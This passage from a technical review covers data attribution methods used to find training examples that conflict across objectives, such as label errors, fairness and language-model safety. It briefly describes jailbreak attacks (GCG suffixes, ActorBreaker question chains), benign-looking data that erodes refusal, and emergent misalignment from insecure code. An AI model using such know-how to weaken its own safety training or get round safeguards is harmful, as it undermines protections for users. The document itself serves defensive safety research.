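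For one misclassified 9, the ten most harmful training images all had flipped labels, and the ten most helpful were all correctly labeled 9s. Only about 17% of the training images labeled "4" were really 9s, so chance cannot plausibly explain the result. The researchers also averaged the scores over all the misclassified images. Almost 90% of the training images with flipped labels scored above one threshold, as did 0.40% of the others, so about 96% of the images above it had flipped labels.

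The method worked much less well on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to negative and trained a larger network. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels. The researchers consider this more than chance would produce, but ten images are too few to tell. A random ten would include at least three flipped images about a third of the time if a fifth of all the images had flipped labels, and about 7% of the time if a tenth did. Across the whole dataset, flipped images tended to have more harmful scores, but they overlapped heavily with the rest. The researchers suggest that the network may not have learned the X-rays well, and that using the Hessian of only its last layer may have made the scores less reliable.

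Some of the other harmful X-rays had odd patterns or artifacts, which may be side features. Correctly labeled images can also be harmful because they resemble an image from another class. With the original MNIST labels, for example, the most harmful training images for a 4 that the model classified as a 2 included several real 2s of similar shape. A harmful score is therefore a reason to check a label, but it does not show that the label is wrong.

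One way to test a suspected labeling error is to compare the effects of removing the examples and reversing their labels. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* applies both to OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. After DPO training, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, as long as they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. For each of 378,000 preference pairs, the researchers measured the difference in the model's internal activations between the two answers, then ranked the pairs by how closely that difference matched the change in behaviour. This produces the same kind of ranked list as an influence score, although the method is not itself an influence score.

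In each of the top five pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. The bottom five had the opposite pattern, and in one the preferred answer declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, while swapping their preferred and rejected answers reduced it by 78%, with a small loss on GSM8K. Goodfire takes this as a sign of systematic mislabeling. The inspected pairs support that reading. The extra reduction from swapping is weaker evidence, because swapping also adds thousands of pairs that teach refusal, which could reduce compliance even if the original labels were defensible. A blind check of the labels would help separate the two explanations.

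### Surface wording and meaning

The themes that readers find also depend on what the scores target. Concept Influence, the method of Kowal and colleagues, scores training data against a direction in the model's activations, such as one for "evil" replies, so wording should matter less than when the target is a single test answer. They tested this on a reply from Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary and extreme political opinions. The reply encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. They grouped the influential training examples using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, each ideally matching one recognizable theme. The leading themes under standard influence scores included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Under concept scores, they included slavery, conspiracy theories and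 criminality, and almost all of their influence came from the extreme half of the data.

Kowal and colleagues also report that the top theme's concept score was nearly 2,000 times as large as the top standard score. That ratio means little, because one score measures a change in loss and the other a change in activation. Their retraining results are better evidence. When they removed whole themes from the same dataset and retrained the model, choosing themes by the concept ranking changed its "evil" score more than choosing them by the standard ranking did. The difference was largest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data. However, the themes are broad, and the top 20% of them covered 70% of the training examples. The experiment therefore supports the concept ranking as a whole more than it supports an explanation based on any single theme.

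Even a small selection of training examples could have a large effect. On a dataset that was half insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report "evil" scores of about 1% after training on all the data and about 10% after training only on the most influential examples.

Concept Influence takes about as long as standard influence scoring, with 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples against 1,161, not counting the inverse Hessian. A faster approximation drops the Hessian and compares the training answer $y$ with the model's own answer $y'$:

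$$v^\top\left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right].$$

A high value means that the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer, so training on it should strengthen the trait. Computing these values took 142 seconds, or 57 without the model's own answer. The fastest version sometimes failed completely to find harmful examples among flawed GSM8K solutions, which look nothing like "evil" text. It did best on OpenAssistant, a dataset of real conversations. A model trained on the 5% of that data ranked safest by this version had the same instruction-following score as one trained on the full dataset, 67, and an "evil" score of 0.8 instead of about 2.3.

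### Linking examples to refusal

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* presents a way to connect a training example with several of the features behind a behaviour at once. The researchers studied refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 75 sparse-autoencoder features whose average activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They put the features' activity on each prompt in a table $X$ and the log-probability of the reply "I can't" in a list $Y$, then fitted a linear model:

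$$W = \left(X^\top X + \lambda I\right)^{-1}X^\top Y.$$

Each weight in $W$ measures how strongly one feature predicts refusal, and $\lambda$ keeps the weights from growing too large. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, the researchers simulated one training step and estimated the change in $W$. A weight can change because the model represents the prompts differently, which changes $X$, or because it refuses more readily, which changes $Y$.

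One example, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog, strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as intended. It also strengthened the link for requests about religious and ethnic groups and weakened it for requests about copyright permission. Another example, a refusal to compare penis sizes, mainly affected a feature for ordinary requests for information. It may therefore have taught the model to be less helpful in general, which would make it a conflicting example for helpfulness and safety.

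The researchers then checked whether the ranking of the 200 examples depended on the evaluation prompts. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.862 between two splits that contained only harmful prompts, and 40 of the top 50 examples were the same. The correlation was between 0.627 and 0.721 when they compared these splits with one that was half harmless. The 0.862 figure overstates the stability because the smaller harmful split appears to be a subset of the larger one. The rankings were also much less stable with only 2,000 prompts. An explanation of why an example matters can therefore change with the choice of evaluation prompts.

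The linear model is also only a rough summary of how Llama refuses. On harmful prompts, it predicted refusal correctly 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome.

In a small retraining test, the researchers removed examples that seemed to mainly affect the wrong features. An AI judge assessed whether each model correctly refused or complied on 200 prompts. Accuracy was 79.5% after training on all 200 examples, 80.0% after automatic removal, and 84.0% after removal with human review of the flagged examples. The largest gain was nine prompts in a single training run, and the researchers did not compare it with random removal. The original model scored 85.0%, but it refused only 74% of the harmful prompts, compared with 96% for the model trained on the human-reviewed data.

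### Do readers invent the patterns?

A serious objection to all of this is that people can find a pattern in almost any ranked list. Kowal and colleagues warn that readers disagree, miss patterns and tend to see what they expect. Someone who checks 100 irrelevant features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about five to look meaningful. Using a model's internal features does not remove the problem, since someone still has to interpret them. In the refusal study, two people judging which flagged examples were misdirected agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The choice of target can also bias the results, because a search along an "evil" direction will tend to return text that looks evil, whether or not that text changed the model most.

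Blind comparison can catch many invented patterns. Developers form a hypothesis using only half of the flagged examples, then take 40 from the other half and pair each with a matched unflagged example. A reader who knows the hypothesis but not the scores picks the example in each pair that shows the proposed feature more clearly. A reader who was only guessing would pick the flagged example in about 20 pairs, and in 27 or more only about 2% of the time. Min and colleagues made a simpler comparison of this kind by having annotators recheck both the highest-ranked choices and random ones.

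Success in a blind comparison shows that the feature correlates with the scores, but the scores could be wrong, or the feature could merely accompany the real cause. Developers can test whether the scores are wrong by removing all the examples with the feature, as long as they predict the effect on both objectives in advance and compare the result with that of removing a matched set of examples. Removal is less useful for testing whether the feature is the real cause. For example, if most narrative arithmetic problems also have short, direct answers, removing them removes both features, and only rewriting the examples can separate the two.

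A ranking can also be useful when no one can fully explain it. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that its scores identified the training examples that mattered most for misalignment. The advice's wrongness and overconfidence only partly explained the ranking, and the researchers found no other convincing explanation.

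## Removing or reweighting conflicting examples in classifiers

Developers can delete conflicting examples, give them less weight or add new data to offset them. Researchers have tried all three in classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a few classes. Classifiers are often small enough to retrain many times, and their accuracy is easy to measure separately for each class or group of people. Much of this work concerns a conflict between accuracy and fairness.

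### Accuracy against fairness

A common measure of unfairness is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a favorable prediction, such as loan approval. Researchers can replace this share with the average of the model's raw scores, which is differentiable, and then train the model on its ordinary loss plus a penalty for the gap.

Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, worked out how one training example acts through these two parts. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$, $\phi_i$ its contribution to the penalty, $f_i$ the model's score for it and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. Removing example $i$ changes the loss on another example $j$ by about

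$$\frac{\eta}{n}\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial f_j}\,\Theta_{ij}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f_i} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial f_i}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $n$ is the number of training examples and $\Theta_{ij}$ is the dot product of the gradients of the two scores. Everything outside the bracket applies equally to the loss and the penalty. Their effects therefore oppose each other exactly when the two derivatives inside the bracket have opposite signs.

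For demographic parity, these signs depend only on the example's group and label. Suppose a loan model gives higher scores to group A than to group B. The penalty pushes scores down in group A and up in group B, while the classification loss pushes scores up for people who repaid and down for people who defaulted. The penalty and the classification loss therefore conflict for members of group A who repaid and members of group B who defaulted. This comparison is narrower than an influence vector because it covers two parts of the training loss, not two validation objectives.

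In the same paper's pruning experiments, Wang, Wang and Liu ranked examples by the size of their influence on fairness, ignoring the sign, so the pruning did not target these conflicts. They kept the examples with the largest influence and trained on them with the fairness penalty. On Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the best balance came from keeping 20% to 40% of the data. On a dataset of online comments, keeping less than 20% made the model's predictions uninformative.

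In *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) gave each training example separate scores for accuracy, fairness and robustness (accuracy on inputs altered to fool the model). In an artificial dataset of 150 training points, most points helped accuracy and most harmed fairness. The majority group was common in the positive class and the minority group was common in the negative class, so many points were of the two kinds that conflict in the loan example.

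The researchers then removed up to 5% of the training data from four real datasets, choosing examples by one score at a time. Removal by the fairness or robustness score improved that objective much more than random removal did. Removal by the accuracy score clearly raised accuracy only on the Bank dataset, by about 10%. They suggest that the models for the other three datasets may already have been close to their best possible accuracy.

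In another experiment, an attack had made a credit model less fair by adding misleading training points. Trimming the data reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.268 to 0.005, but also reduced accuracy from 66.5% to 65.0%. This loss was small relative to the fairness gain, but it could be larger in other cases, because removing examples by their fairness score alone doesn't limit the loss of accuracy.

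### Acquiring examples that help both

In *Fairness Without Harm*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use both scores together and add data instead of removing it. They start with a small labeled training set, a large pool of unlabeled examples and a limited budget for labels. Their method has five steps.

1. Guess a label for each example in the pool, choosing the label with the smallest estimated effect on accuracy.
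2. Compute each example's gradient product with a validation loss for accuracy and another for fairness.
3. Discard every example that harms either objective.
4. Obtain true labels for the examples that most help fairness. Recompute the scores with those labels, and replace any example that no longer qualifies.
5. Continue training on the new examples, and reject the updated model if validation accuracy has fallen too far.

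The method requires people's race, sex or age only for the validation set, which protects the privacy of everyone in the pool. It selects only examples that individually help both objectives, so it excludes conflicting examples even when a combination of them would help both. This may not matter much when the pool is large.

On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, Pang and colleagues trained a model on 2% of the images and used the rest as the pool. For predicting whether a person was young, the gap between men and women was 0.104 with their method and 0.158 with randomly chosen images, and accuracy was 76.3% with both. For predicting whether a person was "attractive", their method reduced the gap from 0.367 to 0.285 but also lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 68.0%, so checking the scores of individual examples did not always prevent harm to the final model.

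The method had little effect on two tabular datasets. On Adult, the gap was 0.214, compared with 0.209 for random selection. On Compas, a dataset about reoffending, it was 0.299, compared with 0.305 for random selection, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

The validation set also gives the method information about people's group membership, which random selection lacks. To test how much this matters, the researchers took a model trained on randomly chosen examples and trained it further on the validation set with a fairness penalty. On Adult, this produced a gap of 0.161 at 76.2% accuracy, smaller than their own method's average gap. On Compas, it reduced the gap to 0.136, but accuracy fell from 69.6% to 60.4%, so influence scores were the safer way to use the validation data there.

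### Giving biased examples less weight

Developers with a fixed dataset can reduce an example's weight without deleting it. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes each training example's influence on a disadvantaged group's total loss and on an advantaged group's. It calculates both losses on the training data, so neither is a validation objective in the usual sense.

IFFair-Uniform gives the same reduced weight, between 0 and 1, to every training example that harms the disadvantaged group and helps the advantaged one. It uses the weight that makes the model fairest while keeping the loss of accuracy within a set limit.

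For each training example, IFFair-Diverse subtracts the influence score on the advantaged group from the score on the disadvantaged group. It can reduce the weight of any example with a negative difference, and it uses a linear program to remove as little weight as possible while meeting targets for fairness and overall loss.

The two versions can select different examples. Suppose three examples have scores of $(-1, 2)$, $(1, 3)$ and $(-3, -1)$ on the disadvantaged and advantaged groups. IFFair-Uniform would change only the example at $(-1, 2)$. IFFair-Diverse could change all three, because their differences are $-3$, $-2$ and $-2$. Yet the example at $(1, 3)$ helps both groups, so removing it would narrow the gap by making the model worse for both. The target for the overall loss offers some protection against this, because removing the example at $(-3, -1)$ narrows the gap just as much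 and improves the overall loss.

Group size creates another problem because each score is a sum over everyone in a group, not an average. The Adult dataset has about twice as many men as women, so an example that helps every person equally would have a score about twice as high for men. IFFair-Diverse would treat that example as biased towards men.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, covering subjects such as credit, income, reoffending and health care, using four measures of fairness. With a simple linear classifier, IFFair-Uniform at least halved the unfairness in 17 of the 28 combinations of dataset and measure, IFFair-Diverse did so in 19, and neither increased it in any. IFFair-Diverse reduced the demographic parity gap by 53.8% on average and the difference in false positive rates by 81.8%. It raised accuracy on four datasets, left it unchanged on one and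 lowered it by about one percentage point on two.

The researchers conclude that the method can improve fairness and performance together, but their results for AUC, which measures how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones, do not support this. In a small neural network, IFFair-Diverse reduced AUC on all seven datasets, by 0.3 to 2.9 points. On LSAC, a dataset about law students, the linear classifier's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 77.8%, but its AUC fell from 0.866 to 0.825. The researchers also did not test reducing the weight of random examples, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect depends on the influence scores.

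### One class against another

The same approach applies when the objectives are the accuracies of different classes. Here an influence vector has one score per class, and a Pareto improvement makes at least one class more accurate without making any less accurate. Nahin and colleagues first tested such vectors on artificial data with a linear classifier. They generated 300 points in each of two classes, then mislabeled 50 points from one class and 20 from the other.

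The mislabeled points harmed both classes. Most of the correctly labeled points helped one class and harmed the other, so deleting every conflicting example would have removed most of the good data. The researchers deleted only the points that harmed both classes, retrained the model and repeated. Accuracy improved each time, and no mislabeled points were left after three rounds. The points farthest from the boundary between the classes were deleted first because they had distorted it most.

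In their other artificial dataset, the influence vectors lay roughly along one line. All the labels were correct, but no straight line could separate the classes. Points near the boundary and points the classifier got wrong had the largest scores, so a large conflict can come from the limits of the model even when the labels are correct.

They then tested the scores on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and two text datasets, Emotion and AG News. For each class, they removed the 10% of training examples with the most helpful scores, retrained the model and measured the accuracy of every class. They did the same with the most harmful examples. Removing helpful examples lowered the target class's accuracy, and removing harmful ones raised it. Effects on the other classes were mixed, but the summed scores predicted them well, with a rank correlation above 0.8 between summed influence and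 the change in accuracy.

That correlation must come partly from effects on classes other than the one whose examples the researchers targeted. In CIFAR-10, each set of removals produces 100 results, one for every pairing of a target class with a measured class, and the two classes are the same in only ten of them. If the scores ranked those ten perfectly and the other 90 at random, the correlation would be about 0.27.

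The pattern may have a simpler explanation. The images that most help a class probably tend to belong to it, and removing images of dogs is likely to make a model predict "dog" less often. Counting the removed images in each class might therefore predict much of the same pattern, but Nahin and colleagues do not report this comparison. The test also concerns large groups of examples, and summed scores can be accurate even when many individual scores have the wrong sign.

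### Searching for better weights

To turn influence vectors into training weights, Nahin and colleagues combine a linear program with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly mixes and alters its best candidates. They call the combination Pareto-LP-GA. Let $P^k(z_i)$ be the influence of example $i$ on class $k$ and $w_i$ its weight. Developers choose a set of target classes $C$, and the program finds weights that maximize

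$$\sum_{k \in C}\sum_i w_i P^k(z_i)$$

subject to a minimum for every class:

$$\sum_i w_i P^k(z_i) \ge \alpha_k \sum_i P^k(z_i).$$

The numbers $\alpha_k$ control how much predicted influence each class must keep. The weights also need an upper limit. Otherwise, if some reweighting helped the target classes without harming the rest, the program could scale it up without limit.

Influence scores alone do not show which values of $\alpha_k$ will work, so the genetic algorithm searches for them.

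1. It starts with random sets of values.
2. For each set, it solves the linear program and trains the model for one epoch (one pass through the training data) with the resulting weights.
3. It rejects the set if any target class fails to improve. Otherwise, it gives the set a lower rating the more accuracy the other classes lose.
4. It combines and alters the best sets, then repeats the process.

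The method has two uses. "Direct improvement" targets classes with low accuracy and measures their progress from the previous epoch. "Course correction" targets classes that became less accurate during an ordinary epoch, then goes back to the start of that epoch and repeats it with new weights.

The search makes it harder to judge what the influence scores contribute. It trains the model once for each candidate weighting and keeps the best result. Because a class's accuracy can change by several points between epochs, some of the gain could come from selecting a lucky epoch. The paper also does not state which data the search used to measure accuracy. If it used the test data, the reported gains would be too high. A fair control would try the same number of random weightings and keep the best.

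### How large the gains are

The paper's first example of direct improvement is epoch 11 of a run on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 81.1% on class 0 and from 66.7% to 74.3% on class 2, relative gains of 16.02% and 11.39%. However, these gains compare the reweighted epoch 11 with epoch 10, and the paper gives no results for epoch 11 without reweighting.

An ordinary epoch can produce gains this large. Between epochs 15 and 16 of unweighted training, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 74.1% on class 2 and from 58.2% to 67.8% on class 3, relative gains of 13.8% and 16.5%. During the reweighted epoch 11, accuracy fell on five of the eight non-target classes, by up to 2.8 percentage points, so that epoch was not a Pareto improvement even over epoch 10.

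At epoch 19, the last of the run, the paper does include an ordinary epoch. The results for the four target classes were:

| Target class | Epoch 18 | Ordinary epoch 19 | Reweighted epoch 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.3% | 72.5% | 70.4% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 78.1% | 78.6% | 81.0% |
| 5 | 75.8% | 81.0% | 79.5% |

Nahin and colleagues highlight a 4.88% relative gain in accuracy on class 5 (79.5% compared with 75.8%), but ordinary training reached 81.0%. Reweighting beat ordinary training on classes 3 and 4 but not on classes 2 and 5. Average accuracy over all ten classes was 83.2% with reweighting and 83.0% without it.

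Course correction is easier to assess because the comparison is always between two versions of the same epoch. At epoch 16, it raised accuracy on the three target classes by 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points over ordinary training, while four other classes lost up to 1.2 points. The target classes remained below their epoch 15 accuracy because the method recovered only about a quarter to a half of what they had lost.

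At epoch 15 of another run, the researchers compared their method with a simple rule that increases the weight of every example in a target class according to how far the class is below average. Their method raised the two target classes by 1.2 and 0.4 points, while the simple rule raised one by 0.2 points and lowered the other by 0.3. But their method also lowered class 7 by 2.1 points, and the simple rule raised it slightly.

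On a subset of ImageNet with 11 broad classes, both the gains and the losses were larger. Compared with an ordinary epoch, course correction raised accuracy on its four target classes by 4.2 to 13.1 points but lowered it on three other classes by 6.3, 7.6 and 9.8 points. Direct improvement also beat the ordinary epoch on all its target classes and raised average accuracy from 39.7% to 42.1%, but accuracy on one non-target class was 48.1%, down from 61.4% with ordinary training. These results are evidence that the weights can raise accuracy on chosen classes, but the method did not achieve a Pareto improvement because accuracy on other classes fell.

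The researchers do not show whether a Pareto improvement was possible. The losses do not rule one out, and the variance share of the first principal component cannot establish that one was available.

The best evidence for the method comes from a two-epoch experiment on CIFAR-10 that compared reweighting with ordinary training from the same starting point. Average accuracy was 0.672 at epoch 15. At epoch 16, it rose to 0.747 with reweighting and fell to 0.655 without it. At epoch 17, it was 0.751 with reweighting and 0.683 without. Accuracy also became more even across classes, with its standard deviation falling from 0.191 to 0.083 with reweighting and to 0.148 without.

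The model in this experiment was unusually inaccurate before reweighting. In the run behind the earlier course-correction results, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 82.2% at epoch 16. Here, class 5 had an accuracy of only 19.5% at epoch 15. Reweighting raised it to 58.9%, which accounts for more than half of the average gain at epoch 16. The method may therefore help most when a class has fallen far behind. Simply increasing that class's weight might have had the same effect, but the two-epoch experiment did not include this comparison.

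### Conflicts between tasks in one model

Developers sometimes train one model for several tasks, with some parameters shared and others specific to each task. Sharing can help when the tasks are related, but it can also worsen the model's performance on a task, which researchers call negative transfer. *Measuring Fine-Grained Relatedness in Multitask Learning via Data Attribution* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends influence scores to this setting with a method called MTIF, which estimates how each training example for one task affects the validation loss of another.

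An example from task $l$ can affect task $k$ only through the shared parameters $\gamma$. If $\sigma$ is the example's weight and $\theta_k$ are the parameters specific to task $k$, then

$$\frac{\partial \theta_k}{\partial \sigma} = -H_k^{-1} C_k\,\frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial \sigma}.$$

The matrix $H_k$ describes how the training objective curves in task $k$'s own parameters, and $C_k$ describes how those parameters interact with the shared ones. The score combines this change with the direct effect of $\gamma$ on the validation loss.

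In a small example, two tasks each have one parameter, $\theta_k$, fitted to 100 training numbers. The numbers average 4 for task 1 and 8 for task 2. Training minimizes the average of $\tfrac12(\theta_k - z)^2$ for each task, plus a penalty $\tfrac12(\theta_k - \gamma)^2$ that draws both parameters towards a shared value $\gamma$. The solution is $\theta_1 = 5$, $\theta_2 = 7$ and $\gamma = 6$.

With validation targets of 4 and 8, a training number of 12 from task 2 scores $+3.75$ on its own task and $-1.25$ on task 1, so it is a conflicting example. Removing it, with all other weights unchanged, should raise the loss on task 2 by 0.0375 and lower the loss on task 1 by 0.0125. Solving the problem again without it gives an increase of 0.0385 and a decrease of 0.0125.

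Another remedy may be possible when the two objectives don't depend on all the same parameters. If training could keep the number 12 from changing $\gamma$, its score would be zero on task 1 and still $+2.5$ on task 2. Developers could then keep much of the example's benefit to task 2 without harming task 1.

Tu and colleagues report that their scores agreed almost perfectly with leave-one-out retraining on artificial data and a small dataset called HAR. They also used the scores to select training data for three image benchmarks, and report consistent improvements in accuracy over other multitask learning methods. Neural networks rarely meet the assumptions used to derive the scores, so the close agreement on small datasets is limited evidence that individual scores are accurate in larger models.

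## Removing or reweighting conflicting examples in language-model training

Retraining a language model takes far more computing power than retraining a small classifier, so researchers usually test a few large changes to the training data instead of many small ones. Most of their experiments pair capability with safety or helpfulness with harmlessness, or cover several skills at once.

### An early score for data that weakens safety

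He and colleagues took a set of dangerous requests and paired each one with a harmful answer and with a refusal. Let $g_{\text{harm}}$ be the average gradient of the loss on the harmful answers, $g_{\text{safe}}$ the average gradient on the refusals, and $g(z)$ the gradient on a training example. Their score is

$$s(z) = g(z)^{\top}g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)^{\top}g_{\text{safe}}.$$

A high score means that training on $z$ should make harmful answers more likely relative to refusals. Both of the score's terms concern safety, and together they form a single influence score, with the sign reversed, for the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the harmful answer.

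He and colleagues found that a small, benign-looking part of a dataset accounts for much of the loss of safety during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 examples that their method selected, a model complied with more than 70% of the harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after fine-tuning on random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or math questions. These examples are enough to make a model less safe, but the experiment leaves open whether removing such examples from a large dataset would protect a model trained on the rest.

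### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

Reddy and colleagues tested removal on the full Tulu 3 dataset of 939,343 examples. They computed gradients with Qwen 3 0.6B, a small language model, and compressed them with SimpleLoRIF, their simplified version of LoRIF. They grouped 43,469 unsafe answers from the SafeRLHF dataset into clusters with similar gradients. They then scored each Tulu 3 example by its similarity to the nearest cluster and removed the 20% with the highest scores. They call the remaining data SafeTulu.

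They then fine-tuned several models on the full SafeTulu dataset and on three versions that each lacked 20% of the examples. One version lost random examples, another lost those that an AI judge rated least safe, and the third lost those with the highest scores by He and colleagues' formula. They trained each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds.

The main safety test used GCG, an attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model is more likely to comply. These are the average attack success rates:

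| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random removal | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Removal by AI judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Removal by He and colleagues' score | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative and refers to Qwen, whose attack success rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. The relative reductions were 20% for the small Llama model, 14% for Olmo and 40% for the larger Llama model. That 40% was a drop of only 4.7 points, and removing examples at random lowered the rate by 2.0 points. SafeTulu also gave the lowest success rates for ActorBreaker, an attack that leads a model towards a harmful answer through a series of innocent-looking questions, but the reductions were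 smaller, between 3.0 and 6.7 points.

Capability changed little on Reddy and colleagues' six tests, which covered general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, coding and medicine. For the two Llama models and Olmo, no average score changed by more than 2.3 points. Refusals of harmless requests that sound suspicious rose by at most 1.6 points and fell in three of the four models, so the models did not become safer by refusing requests indiscriminately.

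Qwen appeared to improve, with its instruction-following score rising from 37.2% to 46.1% and its score on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, rising from 26.3% to 32.7%. But removing examples at random raised the scores nearly as much, to 45.2% and 31.2%. The three runs on the full dataset also varied unusually widely, so one poor run among them probably explains more of the improvement than the filter does.

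The study shows that developers can remove a large group of examples and make a model somewhat safer with little loss of capability. It does not identify conflicting examples, because Reddy and colleagues scored the data only for safety. Some of the removed examples may also have harmed mathematics. Others may have helped it, but with no measurable loss when they were removed because thousands of similar problems remained. Telling these cases apart requires scoring the examples for mathematics too, which would take little extra computation once the training gradients are stored.

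### What the safety filter removed

The filter removed about 40% of the examples in WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu 3 used to train models to handle harmful requests. One removed example is a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography.

This may be because the filter measures similarity only to unsafe answers. A refusal and a harmful answer to the same request share a topic, so their gradients may be partly alike. Suppose a refusal in the training data has a similarity of 5 to unsafe answers and 6 to safe ones. The score used by He and colleagues is $5 - 6 = -1$, so the example counts as good for safety. The SafeTulu filter uses only the 5 and may remove the refusal. But subtracting the safe term did not produce safer models in these experiments. The two methods also differ in whether they compare examples with clusters or with one overall average, so it is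 unclear which difference gave SafeTulu its advantage.

The loss of safety data could also explain why removing more examples stopped helping. In the small Llama model, attack success fell from 38.0% to 35.0% when Reddy and colleagues removed 5% of the data, to 33.7% at 10% and to 30.3% at 20%, but rose to 39.0% at 40%. They suggest that by then the filter had run out of harmful data and was removing examples that support safety. Filtering with the AI judge stopped helping earlier, and its best result was 35.0% at 10%.

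The filter removed 19.4% of the problems modeled on GSM8K but only 7.9% of those in NuminaMath, while the AI judge removed about 15.5% of each. The filter removed 20% of Tulu 3 overall, so the GSM8K-style problems look worse than the NuminaMath problems but no worse than the average example.

In PersonaHub, a collection of tasks, the filter was 1.74 times as likely to remove a request to write a Python function as the average example, and about half as likely to remove a calculus problem. In WildChat, a set of real conversations, it removed English text more often than text in other languages. Length does not explain the pattern, because the removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of the eleven largest parts of Tulu 3. These are only correlations.

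### Whether scores transfer between models

SafeTulu worked for Llama and Olmo even though the gradients came from a small Qwen model. Another experiment by Reddy and colleagues gives a reason for caution. They took models that had developed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code, and collected harmful answers the models gave to questions unrelated to programming. They then tested whether gradients could link those answers to the insecure code, using 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones.

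An insecure code example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time in a fine-tuned Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a fine-tuned Qwen model. When the Qwen model scored the code against Mistral's harmful answers instead of its own, the figure dropped to 24.7%, so secure examples usually scored higher. Reddy and colleagues suggest that an indirect link like the one between insecure code and harmful answers depends more on the particular model than general safety does. Developers who use scores from another model should at least rescore a sample with their own.

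### Measuring task performance and safety together

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses both safety and task performance to decide how much data to remove. Its proxy for safety is the logit of "I", which often begins a refusal, minus the logit of "Sure". It scores each training example by how much training on it should lower this difference, and reports that a single dangerous prompt is enough to compute the scores.

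1. Fine-tune the model on all the data, and stop if it passes a safety test.
2. If it fails, fit one or two bell curves to the scores and use them to choose a threshold. Remove every example above the threshold and fine-tune the original model again.
3. If the new model is still unsafe, lower the threshold. If it is safe but performs the task poorly, raise the threshold.

In the main experiment, Hu and colleagues mixed 1,000 examples of summarizing conversations with 100 harmful answers and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The filter reduced the model's compliance with harmful requests from 98% to 1% and left its summarization score unchanged at 0.53. The results were similar for other tasks. With GSM8K problems in place of the conversations, the filter raised the task score from 0.83 to 0.87 and reduced harmful compliance from 97% to zero. Task performance fell most on a set of easy science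 questions, from 0.97 to 0.94.

These cases are easier than a real conflict because a planted answer about a crime contributes almost nothing to summarization, so little is lost by removing it. The GSM8K result is more informative. The model still refused harmful requests after training on the remaining word problems, which suggests that most of them did little damage to safety in this setup.

The size of an example's gradient can also predict harm to safety, without any safety data. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on different selections of 3,000 examples from Dolly, a benign instruction dataset. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% before fine-tuning to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after training on random examples, and 5.8% after training on examples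 with gradients near the median. Many of the examples with large gradients came from tasks that call for very short answers, unlike the model's usual style.

In the same study, across three models that learned a sequence of tasks, training on the smallest gradients gave lower attack success than training on medium ones but reduced the average task score by 0.8 to 1.9 points. A useful check on filtering by gradient products is therefore to try filtering by gradient size alone, which shows whether the direction of the gradients makes any difference to the results.

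### Balancing several skills

Choosing training data for several skills raises the same problem, but the table of influence scores has more columns. Dai, Zhang and colleagues call their table an attribution matrix. It has a row for each training example and a column for each validation item in each benchmark. They call their balanced selection method BIDS.

BIDS addresses a problem with LESS, which averages an example's influence scores for each benchmark and ranks the example by its highest average. In experiments with Llama-3-8B, LESS chose more examples for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than for any other benchmark. Yet the model scored 64.7% on MMLU after training on the selected 10% of the data, and 64.9% after training on a random 10%. MMLU answers are very short, and for six of the seven benchmarks, shorter answers were associated with higher influence scores. The high scores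 may therefore have reflected the length of the validation answers more than any benefit from training.

After rescaling the columns, BIDS builds the selection one example at a time. If $A_{ij}$ is the rescaled influence of example $i$ on validation item $j$, and $T$ is the set chosen so far, it adds the example with the highest value of

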